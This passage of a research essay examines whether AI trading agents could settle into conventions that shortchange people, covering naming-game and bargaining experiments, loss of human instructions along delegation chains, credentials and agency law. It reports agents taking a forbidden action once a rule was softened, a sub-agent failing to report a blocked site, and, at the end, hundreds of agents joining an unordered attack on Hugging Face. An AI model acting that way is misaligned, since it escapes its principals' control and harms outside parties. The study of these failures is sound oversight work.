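| **Memory** | A fixed number of past encounters | Whatever record the operator supplies, from nothing to every deal a firm has made |
| **Source of variation** | Independent random claims | Randomness in the model's output, differences in prompts, new model versions |
| **Copying of success** | None in Axtell's version; in some others, agents copy group members who earn more | Firms can switch to agents that save money, and developers can train on records of good deals |
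| **Shared weights** (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) | None | Many agents can run on one model and respond alike to the same record |
| **Retraining** | None | A few developers can change a large number of agents at once |
| **Instructions** | None; payoffs and memory determine every claim | A prompt can set a rule that the agent follows whatever the record shows |

Shared weights make it easier for a convention to start, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake at the same time. In the simulation, by contrast, agents make mistakes independently, so a long run of accidental high claims is very rare.

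One developer may also be able to start a convention that it can't end. Suppose a model runs half of all purchasing agents, and an update to it pushes the share of agents claiming 70 past the 40% threshold, so people start claiming 30. Once enough people do, the other half of the agents gain by claiming 70 too. If the developer then reverses the update, that other half still claims 70, so people go on claiming 30.

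Instructions could push agents toward a convention or away from one. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, it was a Nash equilibrium for all four to take the harmful action. Agents given a description of their role's motives almost never reached that equilibrium, even when they could see the full payoff table. When agents saw the payoffs but had no such description, two Qwen models reached it in 65% to 90% of runs, while a Llama and a Mistral model still did not.

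Removing the roles didn't always make agents better at following payoffs. In the scenarios where the green outcome was an equilibrium, it cut the larger Qwen model's rate of reaching equilibrium from 96.1% to 16.6%. Each game lasted only one round, so no agent could find out that its role was costing it money. A purchasing agent told to be a fair partner might offer the sawmill owner half at first, but the experiment can't show whether it would still do so after a hundred deals in which people had accepted 30.

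### The naming game

Most of the evidence on conventions among AI agents comes from the naming game. A program picks two agents at random from a group, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Both agents see and remember the result, and the program picks another pair. The agents get no points for agreement across the whole group.

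In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with language-model agents. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents remembered their last five interactions. The names were single letters, listed in a new random order each time. With each of the four models tested, groups of 24 agents settled on one letter out of ten. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement, with about as many interactions per agent as the smaller groups.

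When Llama 3.1 agents had only two letters to choose from, they repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, tested two rules that might explain such choices. They placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each had three neighbours. Under the first rule, which Axtell and colleagues' agents follow, an agent expects its next partner to do what recent partners did and chooses the best reply. Under the second, which Weisbuch's agents follow, an agent repeats the choice that has brought it the highest payoffs. Both rules predicted choices far better than chance, and the rule based on expectations fitted better at every memory length.

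That result favours the model in which classes can form without a biased start, but the naming game can't distinguish between two versions of the rule. If a share *b* of an agent's remembered partners chose a certain name, choosing it brings an expected

100 × *b* − 50 × (1 − *b*) = 150 × *b* − 50 points.

When agents are trying to agree on a name, the most common name in an agent's memory always has the highest expected payoff. An agent that weighs its whole memory therefore makes the same choice as one that responds only to the most common behaviour. In the demand game the two rules lead to different claims, and Poza and colleagues found that classes formed much more often when agents responded only to the most common behaviour.

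Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also showed 240 of the recorded histories to models from two other developers. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%, compared with 10% expected by chance. Firms that buy agents from different developers might therefore get similar responses to the same price record, at least when the best reply is as obvious as it is in this game.

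Some networks did not settle on a single name. More names remained in use when networks were clustered, meaning that neighbours tended to share neighbours, and when agents had longer memories. Agents that connected different clusters matched their partners less often than others in the same network because they received conflicting signals. The continued use of several names resembles the regional norms in Poza and colleagues' grid simulations.

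### Biases that appear only in groups

Ashery and colleagues found that some letters became the agreed name far more often than others, even though all letters are equally good names, and that the favourites depended on the model. Part of this came from preferences that single agents already had. For example, when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, nearly all of them chose A first. But some groups favoured a name even though their members, tested alone, did not.

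When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they opened with M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By their third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time. The increase came from how they responded to their memories of earlier interactions. Agents that had chosen M and then Q, and failed to match their partner both times, went back to M in 85% of cases. Agents that had chosen Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q in only 45%. This made M slightly more common, so agents met it more often in later rounds and adopted it. Testing only the agents' first choices would not have revealed this bias.

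*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines how such effects depend on the number of agents. Running thousands of language-model agents is expensive, but an agent that recalls up to five interactions and chooses between two words can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers therefore recorded how likely each model was to choose each word with each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size. They tested four models and 11 pairs of words, many of them socially loaded.

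In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create one where they had none. For example, Llama agents on their own favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where the model's own tendencies decide it. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Two word pairs were exceptions, because large Llama groups often failed to agree on either word.

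In Axtell and colleagues' simulation, luck decides which group gets the large share. If bargaining agents behaved like Flint and colleagues' agents, luck would matter much less in a large market. Markets running on the same model would tend towards the same convention, but a different model might produce the opposite one. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents, for instance, settled on "her" over "his", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

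This would make a bad outcome more certain where it occurred, but also easier to foresee. Before release, a developer could record its model's responses to short histories of deals and simulate a large market. A trial with ten agents might be misleading. The outcome in a market with several models is less clear, because each simulated group used only one.

### Conventions that never form or never tip

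Once a group had agreed on a name, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used a different one. The rest of the group switched when the share of committed agents was large enough. That share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. The 2% came from groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, where it means one agent. Groups were harder to move away from a name their model tended to favour. Some Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favoured name abandoned it without any committed agents.

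These figures cast doubt on whether thresholds from the payoff table, such as the 29% of people who must hold out to end an unequal convention, can predict what AI agents would do. The naming game's payoffs are the same for every model and every name, so payoffs alone can't explain a range from 2% to 67%.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* compared twelve small open-weight models with people. In human experiments, the tipping point was between 21% and 25% of the group. The benchmark could estimate a tipping point for seven models, and none fell in that range. Groups of two of these models tipped at 20%, and groups of the other five needed 30% or more. With two other models, even the largest share tested, 40%, was not enough. With two more, no convention formed.

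Some of these failures depended on details of the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B never formed a convention under the standard instructions but always did when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. A purchasing agent's instructions are probably closer to the self-interested version, so a failure under the standard instructions is weak evidence that no convention would form in trade. Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described their character in a sentence, but in none when it used a table.

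Barrie and Törnberg object that the models' training data may have included descriptions of naming games, and that the models may simply be reproducing the published result. Ashery and colleagues' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that groups showed biases their individual members lacked. It also notes that agreement within one pair doesn't guarantee agreement across the group, because each agent later meets others with different histories.

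The benchmark's results give each side some support. Groups running on six of its models reached a convention within 50 interactions, the earliest its rule could detect one. In the five with surviving detailed records, the agents chose the first name on the list in all of the first 20 interactions. When each agent saw the names in a different order, these five took 75 to 129 interactions but still settled on the same name every time. The agents agreed partly because they made similar guesses and partly because they adjusted to each other.

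If AI agents make the same guesses, that could matter in trade, whatever the reason. Two copies of one model might expect the same division of the gain from a load of timber before they had ever made a deal, and the sawmill owner might not share that expectation.

### Games with a losing side

An agent in the naming game doesn't benefit more from one name than another, and both partners have to choose the same name. The game therefore can't show whether agents would settle on a convention that favours one side and gives each side a different role.

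Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which language-model agents repeatedly play a demand game with visible tags, or one in which people form one tagged group and AI agents the other. Several studies include parts of these designs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a Nash demand game over 100 tokens, but its description of the game mentions no groups. In *GLEE* (2024), people bargained against language models. They did considerably worse than the models in one of the game's two roles and significantly better in the other, so being human was not a consistent disadvantage.

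Chen's experiment comes closest. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points between their peers. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep some for itself. On 11 of 15 OpenAI models, the shared history added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism. Without that history, the group names produced only about 2 points.

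Chen found that the effect extended to newcomers whom the agent knew only by their group's name. A class convention has to generalise in this way, because the purchasing agent must form expectations about a sawmill owner it has never dealt with. Agents on all 15 models also followed norms that worked against their own group, favouring the other group when a scripted history showed members of their own group doing so.

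But nobody in Chen's game could refuse an offer, so no deal could fail and nobody had to choose between holding out and giving way. Agents on 11 models also favoured an outsider who had been generous over a member of their own group who had been stingy, while those on the four smallest models still favoured their own group. A sawmill owner known for refusing anything below 950 might therefore get better terms than other people, if agents could look up her record.

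The demand game's thresholds also assume that both sides give way exactly when doing so benefits them. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* tested something similar by offering agents between 10 and 50 points, or 40 if they refused. An agent trying to maximize its points would refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. Only one of the twelve models did this, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Another accepted every offer, even 10 points. Larger models may do better, but some sellers may use small ones because they are cheap.

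#### People and AI agents in the same game

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) studied whether people and AI agents form conventions with each other. In each round, one partner described an ambiguous figure made of geometric shapes and the other had to pick it out of a grid. Each pair played 50 rounds, describing each of ten figures five times. The participants did not know whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

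| Pair | Correct picks in the first ten rounds | Correct picks in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

People soon found short labels such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 described the shapes at length. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a label that GPT-5 did not adopt. The researchers then told GPT-5 to use brief analogies as people do. Its messages became as short as people's, but mixed pairs still made more mistakes than pairs of people.

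Both partners wanted the same result in this game, so it doesn't test who would win a dispute over money. But it suggests that agents could develop a routine with each other well before they had one with people. In the timber trade, that would mean more failed deals between agents and people, and the side with worse alternatives would be under more pressure to adapt.

It is also hard to predict how mixed groups of people and AI agents will behave from groups of only one or the other. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups that repeatedly played a description game, and found that the results did not move steadily in one direction as the share rose. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people and GPT-4o agents did about equally well in the same bargaining game. People proposed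 trades that looked fairer, while GPT-4o's proposals left other models in its group a substantial gain and were accepted more often. Agents in a market could be this accommodating to one another and still treat outsiders differently, but the experiment did not test that.

### What learning algorithms do when they bargain

Some evidence on games with a losing side is mathematical. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* describes a market in which firms and job candidates meet and take turns proposing how to divide the gain from a hire. Delay shrinks the gain, and either party can leave to look for someone else, at a cost. All candidates have the same skills, and who makes the first offer is random.

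Many different divisions are still equilibria. Suppose each round of delay reduces the gain by 10%, walking away costs a tenth of the original gain, and there are two equally common types of candidate. The paper's formulas then give an equilibrium in which one type gets about 90% of the gain and the other less than 6%. Other equilibria include an even split for everyone and a division in which firms take nearly everything from both types.

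Unequal splits can last because everyone has the same view of what refusing an offer is worth. The sawmill owner would be in the same position if every purchasing agent offered people 30. Even with ten possible buyers, she would gain nothing by refusing, since she would only lose time finding another offer of 30. Another buyer protects her only if that buyer doesn't follow the convention.

This theorem shows which divisions can last, but not how bargainers would arrive at one. A separate result addresses learning in a simpler two-player game. In its one-round version, one player makes an offer and the other sets the lowest offer it will accept. After each game, both players see what every choice open to them would have earned against the opponent's actual choice. They then move towards the choice that would have earned the most so far, using an algorithm called Follow the Regularized Leader.

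Under the conditions of the theorem, the responder's final share is the lowest of three starting numbers: the first offer, the responder's initial minimum and a reference point built into the responder's algorithm. If the purchasing agent first offers 30 and the seller's algorithm starts with a minimum of 50 and a reference point of 60, the seller ends up with 30. With two rounds of bargaining, the same firm could open by offering two candidates half each and end up giving one 5% and the other 95%, even though the candidates differed only in their starting strategies.

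But the result doesn't show that such unequal splits are likely in trade:

- The starting points and the rule for breaking ties determine the outcome, and nothing in the theory makes an unequal start more likely than an equal one.
- The learners see what every alternative would have earned. A purchasing agent sees only the replies to offers it actually made.
- The paper proves that the algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight, which is a reason to use it. That proof requires different settings from the proofs that it reaches an unequal split.

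The learning result also involves no groups. Each pair arrives at its own split, so if many pairs learned separately, some deals would be good for people and others bad. A class convention would emerge only if starting points differed between people and software, for example because people started out willing to accept less than software did, or because agents started out offering less to people.

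### Where trained models start

In Weisbuch's model, too, an unequal convention arises only from a skewed start. Trained language models don't start out neutral, because they already have habits from human writing and from their developers' training. Those habits could skew the start towards an unequal convention or equally towards a fair one, but this is an inference from his model that nobody has tested on AI agents.

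When they had 100 points to divide with another player, seven of the benchmark's twelve models offered about half on average. One offered 60, one offered 40, and three offered only 20 to 22. If purchasing agents ran on one of those three, and people with few other buyers accepted their offers, the market would start with the imbalance that Weisbuch's model requires.

Current frontier models look more even-handed. In Chen's experiment, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly between the two groups in 590 of 592 decisions after real interaction, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also showed almost no favouritism. A market that started with even splits would probably keep them for a long time, because so few agents would press people for more that giving way would not be worthwhile.

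But GPT-6 Astra's even-handedness depended on its record. It responded strongly when Chen gave it a scripted history in which each group favoured its own members. A purchasing agent that would otherwise split evenly might likewise continue an unequal pattern if the furniture maker gave it the firm's old price files.

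## Whether human control survives long chains of delegation

A principal who dislikes unequal prices can tell their agent to treat people fairly, but this works only if the instruction reaches the agent that sets the price. That may be a different agent, because an assistant may hire a second agent, which hires a third, forming a delegation chain.

Suppose a family asks its AI assistant to arrange a house move. The family gives it a date, a $1,500 limit and a warning about the piano, and tells it to treat people fairly. The assistant hires a booking agent run by a removals platform. The booking agent picks movers and hires a price negotiator, which haggles with a van owner who answers her own messages.

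The request for fairness could get lost at any of the three links. The assistant's brief to the booking agent might list only the date, the budget and the piano, because those are what a booking needs. If the request gets through, the booking agent might shorten it to "be polite to suppliers". A negotiator that receives the full request may still treat whatever price van owners accepted last month as fair.

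It would be hard for anyone to notice that the family's request had been lost. The family sees a van on the right day and a bill below its limit. The van owner knows that her price was low, but not what the family asked for. The platform has a log of the haggling, but if the request dropped out at the first link, the log doesn't include it. The assistant has the request but may never see the haggling. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for online research, the main agent gets a report from each sub-agent but can't observe the steps behind it.

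### The control-loss formula

Economists studied this problem in human firms long before AI agents existed. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that firms can't grow without limit because each layer of managers loses some of what the people at the top intended. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a line. In one, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people copied it in turn. Williamson stressed that such losses occur even when everyone in the firm wants the same thing.

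Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out his model. Let *a* be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If *a* is the same at every link, the fraction left after *n* links is

*a* × *a* × … × *a* = *a*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Kept at each link (*a*) | Left after 3 links | Left after 5 links | Left after 10 links |
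|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.97 | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The second row also shows the effect of halving the first row's loss per link, which might happen if the receiving agent asks the sender to check its understanding. Ten links then preserve 60% of the intention instead of 35%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the formula to chains of AI agents and uses the third row as its example, though the 3% loss per link is illustrative rather than measured.

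Ten links would be a long chain today. SearchSwarm's sub-agents can't hire further agents, so its chains have one link between agents.

The formula assumes that every link loses the same fraction. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) offers a rough check, although it measures damage to documents over repeated interactions, not to instructions passed between agents. GPT-4o scored 45.6% after two interactions. At that rate, its score after 20 would have been below 0.1%. It was actually 14.7%, so most of the damage came early. Three newer frontier models lost only 25% on average over 20 interactions. The type of document also mattered, since 17 of the 19 models tested handled Python code without loss.

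The formula also assumes that an intention shrinks evenly. But a single request like the family's either arrives or doesn't, so *a* has to be the probability that a link passes it on. Averaging this probability over all requests can mislead. Suppose a tenth of the family's requests concern how to treat people, and agents always drop those at the first link but pass on everything else. Then 90% of the requests survive even ten links, but the request for fairness never gets past the first.

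Finally, the formula assumes that later links can't restore what earlier ones lost. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this assumption by arguing that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original, in reply to the economists Marris and Mueller, who thought monitoring could undo some of the errors. That is true of Bartlett's volunteers, who saw only the previous drawing. But the assistant can attach the family's exact words to its brief, and every later agent can do the same, so the negotiator could read the original with almost no extra work.

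Even for human firms, economists dispute how much loss of control limits size. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that it sets no limit if employees can't tell when a supervisor is watching them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider that argument refuted. Mookherjee is more sympathetic to it in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (2006), and writes that limits on firm size proved harder to derive from supervision than Williamson had imagined.

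### When delegation costs nothing

*Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995) reports a more hopeful result about a different kind of loss, caused by conflicting interests. As Mookherjee explains in his survey, a buyer hires a main supplier, which hires a subcontractor. Each supplier knows its own costs, but the buyer knows neither supplier's. The main supplier tends to keep too much of the work for itself, and it can add a markup to the subcontractor's price because the buyer can't see what the subcontractor was paid.

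Under three conditions, the buyer nevertheless does as well as it could by dealing with both suppliers directly.

| Condition | What it lets the buyer do | Whether the family's chain would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer can observe what the main supplier paid the subcontractor, or how much of the work it did itself | Reward the supplier for passing on the right amount of work | Only if the platform shares its receipts |
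| The buyer agrees terms with the main supplier before that supplier contacts the subcontractor | Set the terms before the supplier can exploit what it learns about the subcontractor's costs | Often, but not if the platform already has a standing deal with the negotiator's operator |
| The main supplier doesn't mind risk and can bear losses | Charge the supplier in advance for the profit it will make from private knowledge | Not by the software alone, which owns nothing, but perhaps by a large firm behind it |

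A long chain of delegation need not by itself cause a loss either. Mookherjee describes an extension to hierarchies with many layers, where the same conditions remove the loss at every level as long as the hierarchy matches how production divides into parts.

But the theorem assumes that sending messages uses no resources. It therefore leaves out the garbling that Williamson described, which can occur even when nobody in the chain has a conflicting interest. LaCroix similarly argues that gaps in information can cause an AI agent to act against its principal's wishes even when its objective is exactly right.

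The result also covers only what the buyer can observe and pay for. With receipts for every step, the family could make sure nobody overcharged it. Fairness to the van owner would enter the contract only if someone expressed it as a number, such as a minimum share of the gain. Mookherjee notes that the arrangement is also open to collusion. Because the buyer has to subsidise subcontracting, the main supplier gains by exaggerating what the subcontractor cost.

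### What passes from one agent to the next

Several experiments from 2026 measure the kind of loss that the theorem leaves out. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested rules that forbid an action until a condition is met. For example, an employee wants to send a vendor summary outside the company, but the required security approval is missing. One model call reviews the case and spots the problem, and another writes a note for the next agent, the executor. The executor sees the note, but not the full policy, and chooses an action. The reviewer identified the rule correctly in all 1,296 runs, so any later loss arose in the handoff.

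| How the note treated the rule | Notes in which the rule lost its force | Runs in which the executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it in directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left the approval to someone further down | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

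The rule often remained visible after it had stopped having any effect. In the vendor example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the executor asked to send the summary. "Treat people fairly" could weaken into "be polite" in the same way.

These percentages don't estimate how often rules fail in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues chose rewriting methods that made the rule harder to preserve, and they simulated all the steps of each longer chain in a single model response. They also instructed the executor to proceed when a note contained only a caveat, so some forbidden actions followed directly from the design.

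In a repair test, the researchers put the full rule back into 64 notes, most of them damaged, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When they left the notes alone and told the executor to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but the rule still had no force in 95.3% of the notes. An auditor who looked only at the executor's actions would have thought the handoff was working, yet the next agent to use the same note might not have been told to check.

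*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measures losses that the researchers did not provoke. In its system, a coordinating agent describes programming work to a sub-agent in free text. On tasks with file attachments, the coordinating agent had the name of a data field that the program needed but failed to pass it on in 29 of 126 cases, or 23%. On the other four tasks, this never happened in 166 cases. One system can therefore have an *a* of 0.77 for one kind of detail and 1 for another. The 23% is a lower bound because the count excludes details that the coordinating agent passed on too late.

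In the simulated office work of *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), some agents also never called the specialist that their instructions named, and others called it without providing the information it needed. Information can also be lost when agents report back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that could not open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. It didn't report this, so the agent above it kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. If the van owner complained to the negotiator that its offer was unfair, the negotiator could similarly fail to pass her complaint on.

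Even one link can carry a request about manner poorly, since instructions to be aggressive made no clear difference in Project Deal.

#### What fills the gap

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) used political judgements to study what agents do when an instruction fades. Chains of three agents considered whether 32 Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in the 2025 recall votes. Every agent read the same official evidence and passed its verdict and reasons to the next. The first agent also read ten social media comments, most of them in favour of recall.

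On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first agent's verdict by 0.171 towards recall. The shift fell to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, so the first handoff preserved 61% of the shift and the second preserved 74% of what remained. The later agents moved part of the way back to the verdict they would have reached from the official evidence alone, and they corrected more when the verdict they received was further from it. Agents repeated the verdict they received 76% of the time when the sender ran on the same model, but only 53% when it ran on a different one.

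If instructions weaken along a chain as these verdicts did, the negotiator's own leanings matter more as the chain grows. A negotiator that tends to split evenly would treat the van owner fairly even without the family's request, while one whose price files show van owners settling for little might drift back to low offers despite receiving it. This drift would protect people from some harmful instructions, since the chain also weakened what amounted to an attempt at manipulation.

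Agents seem to influence later agents more when they pass on their reasons as well as their conclusions. When an agent passed on only its verdict and confidence, later agents' verdicts differed by 0.021 from those they reached unaided. When it also passed on its reasons, the difference was 0.097. The family might therefore do better to explain why it cares about van owners than to add two words about fairness. But the agents in this experiment were forming opinions, not carrying out orders, so the comparison is only suggestive.

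### Tracing who authorised what

If a rule can disappear unnoticed, one remedy is to make each agent question its instructions, and another is to record what each agent may do. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a framework that covers both. They argue that delegating a task requires passing on authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work.

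Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For current models, that range includes nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, and "get the lowest price" is well inside it. As chains lengthen, a slight misreading can pass from agent to agent because none of them stops to ask what the person wanted. They want agents to challenge permissible but ambiguous instructions or ask a human about them.

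A person can reliably oversee only so many agents, a limit the paper discusses as span of control. If a family had to approve every doubtful offer, delegating would save it little effort over calling the van owner directly.

Credentials require less of the family. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three digital tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, signed by the user, states what the agent may do and when that permission expires. The van owner's software could check them before accepting a booking. Many agents instead log in as the user, so outside services can't tell whether the user or the agent is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both, which give an auditable record of the first link in the chain, from user to agent.

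Later links are harder to trace. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no widely deployed token format carries a verifiable record of a whole chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) objects that token-passing schemes don't deal with agents that hire further agents, and proposes requiring every authorised agent to connect back to a user with the relevant permission. Newer designs fill some of the gaps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several, including one that lets a user withdraw authority along one path while an agent shared with others keeps its access. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed approval to the contents of a transaction and returns a receipt.

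Such records would show that the negotiator had permission to book the van, but not whether it bargained fairly, because it can drive a hard bargain without exceeding its spending limit. The records could even help it drive a harder one. Under a principle called scope attenuation, each agent may narrow the permissions it passes on but never widen them. The family's limit of 1,500 dollars might become 1,200 for the booking agent and 900 for the negotiator. If the van owner can read the 900 dollar limit, it works like the fixed limits that Schelling described, even though the family would have paid more.

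Credentials could also help agents tell people from machines. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, for example, authenticates agents to merchants. This has a legitimate purpose, but in simulations by Popa-Wyatt and colleagues, confusion over tags made unfair conventions rarer, and a reliable certificate would remove that confusion.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each important rule as a signed record and having software check every critical action against it, so that the rule no longer depends on agents remembering it. This requires rules that a program can test. "Treat people fairly" is too vague, but a program could test "Make a human mover the same opening offer as an agent for the same job" if the negotiator kept suitable records.

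### The law on subagents

Tracing matters most if the law holds someone responsible for what the negotiator did. The rules for human intermediaries are fairly settled. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. An agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done.

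A subagent is someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. UpCounsel's *Subagents*, a guide on a commercial legal site, lists three grounds for appointing one: the principal expressly allows it, it is customary in the trade, or an emergency requires it. The appointing agent normally answers to the principal for the subagent's conduct. What an agent learns in the course of its duties also generally counts as known to the principal (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

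If all three intermediaries in the house move were people, the family could hold the assistant responsible for a negotiator who ignored the family's request, and the van owner could hold the family to the agreed price.

Software doesn't fit this scheme. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. On that view, the family's assistant can't appoint a subagent, and a court has to ask which person or firm used which tool. UNCITRAL's Model Law similarly attributes an action to the person who uses a system to perform it. But the family, the assistant's provider and the removals platform each used a system for part of the move.

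It is unclear whether the family hired the negotiator through its tools or the platform used it as an independent business. Custom can authorise a human agent to appoint subagents, but there is little custom yet about software that hires software. If the negotiator's log shows that it presses people harder than it presses machines, the family may or may not count as knowing this. A test based on what an agent "reasonably believes" is also hard to apply to a program that the law does not treat as a person.

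Clearer rules might still change little for the van owner, since she usually has no claim over a low price she accepted. The family can complain that its instruction was broken, but the breach saved it money, so it would struggle to show a loss.

### How weak control affects a convention

A long chain of delegation could help an unequal convention take hold in the demand game. Suppose every principal asks for fairness, each link passes the request on with a probability of 0.9, and every negotiator that doesn't receive it claims 70 from unaided people. With four links, 34% of negotiators claim 70. With five, 41% do, which is just above the 40% threshold at which people do better to accept the smaller share.

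The important assumption is that negotiators press people when nobody tells them otherwise, which requires an existing bias or a price record from which they have learned to do so. If they split evenly by default, as GPT-6 Astra nearly always did in Chen's experiment, a lost request changes nothing, however long the chain is. If they press people and agents alike by default, the market becomes harsher for everyone, but no class system forms. Weak control can remove a safeguard against a class convention, but something else has to make agents treat people differently from other agents.

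The argument about chains is more convincing for a convention that already exists. Suppose all agents claim 70 from people, and 80% of principals decide they want an even split. If they instructed their negotiators directly, 80% of agents would change their claims, well above the 60% at which people do better by holding out for half. If the instructions instead passed through five links that each preserved 90% of them, only 47% of agents would change their claims. People would still do better by giving way, so the convention would survive even though most principals had rejected it. Principals could learn little about why from their bills, which don't show what the van owner would have received under an even split.

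The repaired notes in the experiment by Sun and colleagues suggest that this effect also has a fairly simple remedy if agents can copy the request word for word into every brief. A platform could also put the rule into its negotiators' standing instructions, so that agents would not have to pass it down the chain.

Instructions can also be lost without money being lost. The negotiator may ignore the family's wishes and still save it 200 dollars. Any part of that saving that firms along the chain keep isn't leakage, because it goes to their owners and staff. The money would stop reaching people only if an agent kept it or spent it on something no person wanted, and an agent has no reason to do that even when many instructions are lost along the chain.

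## Whether agents come to have incentives of their own

Agents' gains fail to reach people only if something leads agents to keep them or to spend them on ends that no person chose. An agent-level incentive is a regular pressure, not set by any principal, on what agents do. Such incentives could raise λ, the share of agents' gains that reaches no human, and could also change how agents treat the people they deal with.

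The definition doesn't assume that agents feel or want anything. Suppose furniture makers drop any purchasing agent that takes more than a day to close a deal. A year later, the agents still in use are fast, perhaps because they skip sellers who answer slowly. This can happen without any maker asking for it or any agent wanting to survive. If the makers then tell their agents to be patient with human sellers but keep dropping slow agents, the patient ones will disappear again.

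### What training and selection reward

A developer typically trains an agent by scoring its attempts at many tasks and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is only a proxy for what a future owner will want, so habits that raised the score can persist in real trade even where they don't help the owner.

Suppose a developer scores practice negotiations by the agent's share plus a bonus *c* for closing the deal. In the demand game, where *q* is the share of people who claim 30, claiming 70 now beats claiming 50 when

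(70 + *c*) × *q* > 50 + *c*.

Without a bonus for closing deals, the agent claims 70 once more than 71% of people accept 30. A bonus of 50 raises that threshold to 83%, because the agent loses more when a deal fails. The bonus also makes the agent give way once more than 20% of people claim 70, rather than 40%. Rewarding agents for closing deals therefore makes them less demanding towards people who might refuse, but it doesn't help people who always accept 30, since those deals close anyway.

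A model can also pick up a bias from its practice partners. If the simulated people in training usually settle for 30 and the simulated agents hold out for 50, the model may learn to press anyone who writes like a person. It would then enter its first real deal with the initial bias that Weisbuch's model requires.

Agents can also act together in ways that no principal intended. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This is evidence that agents can coordinate, but they weren't following a convention against humans.

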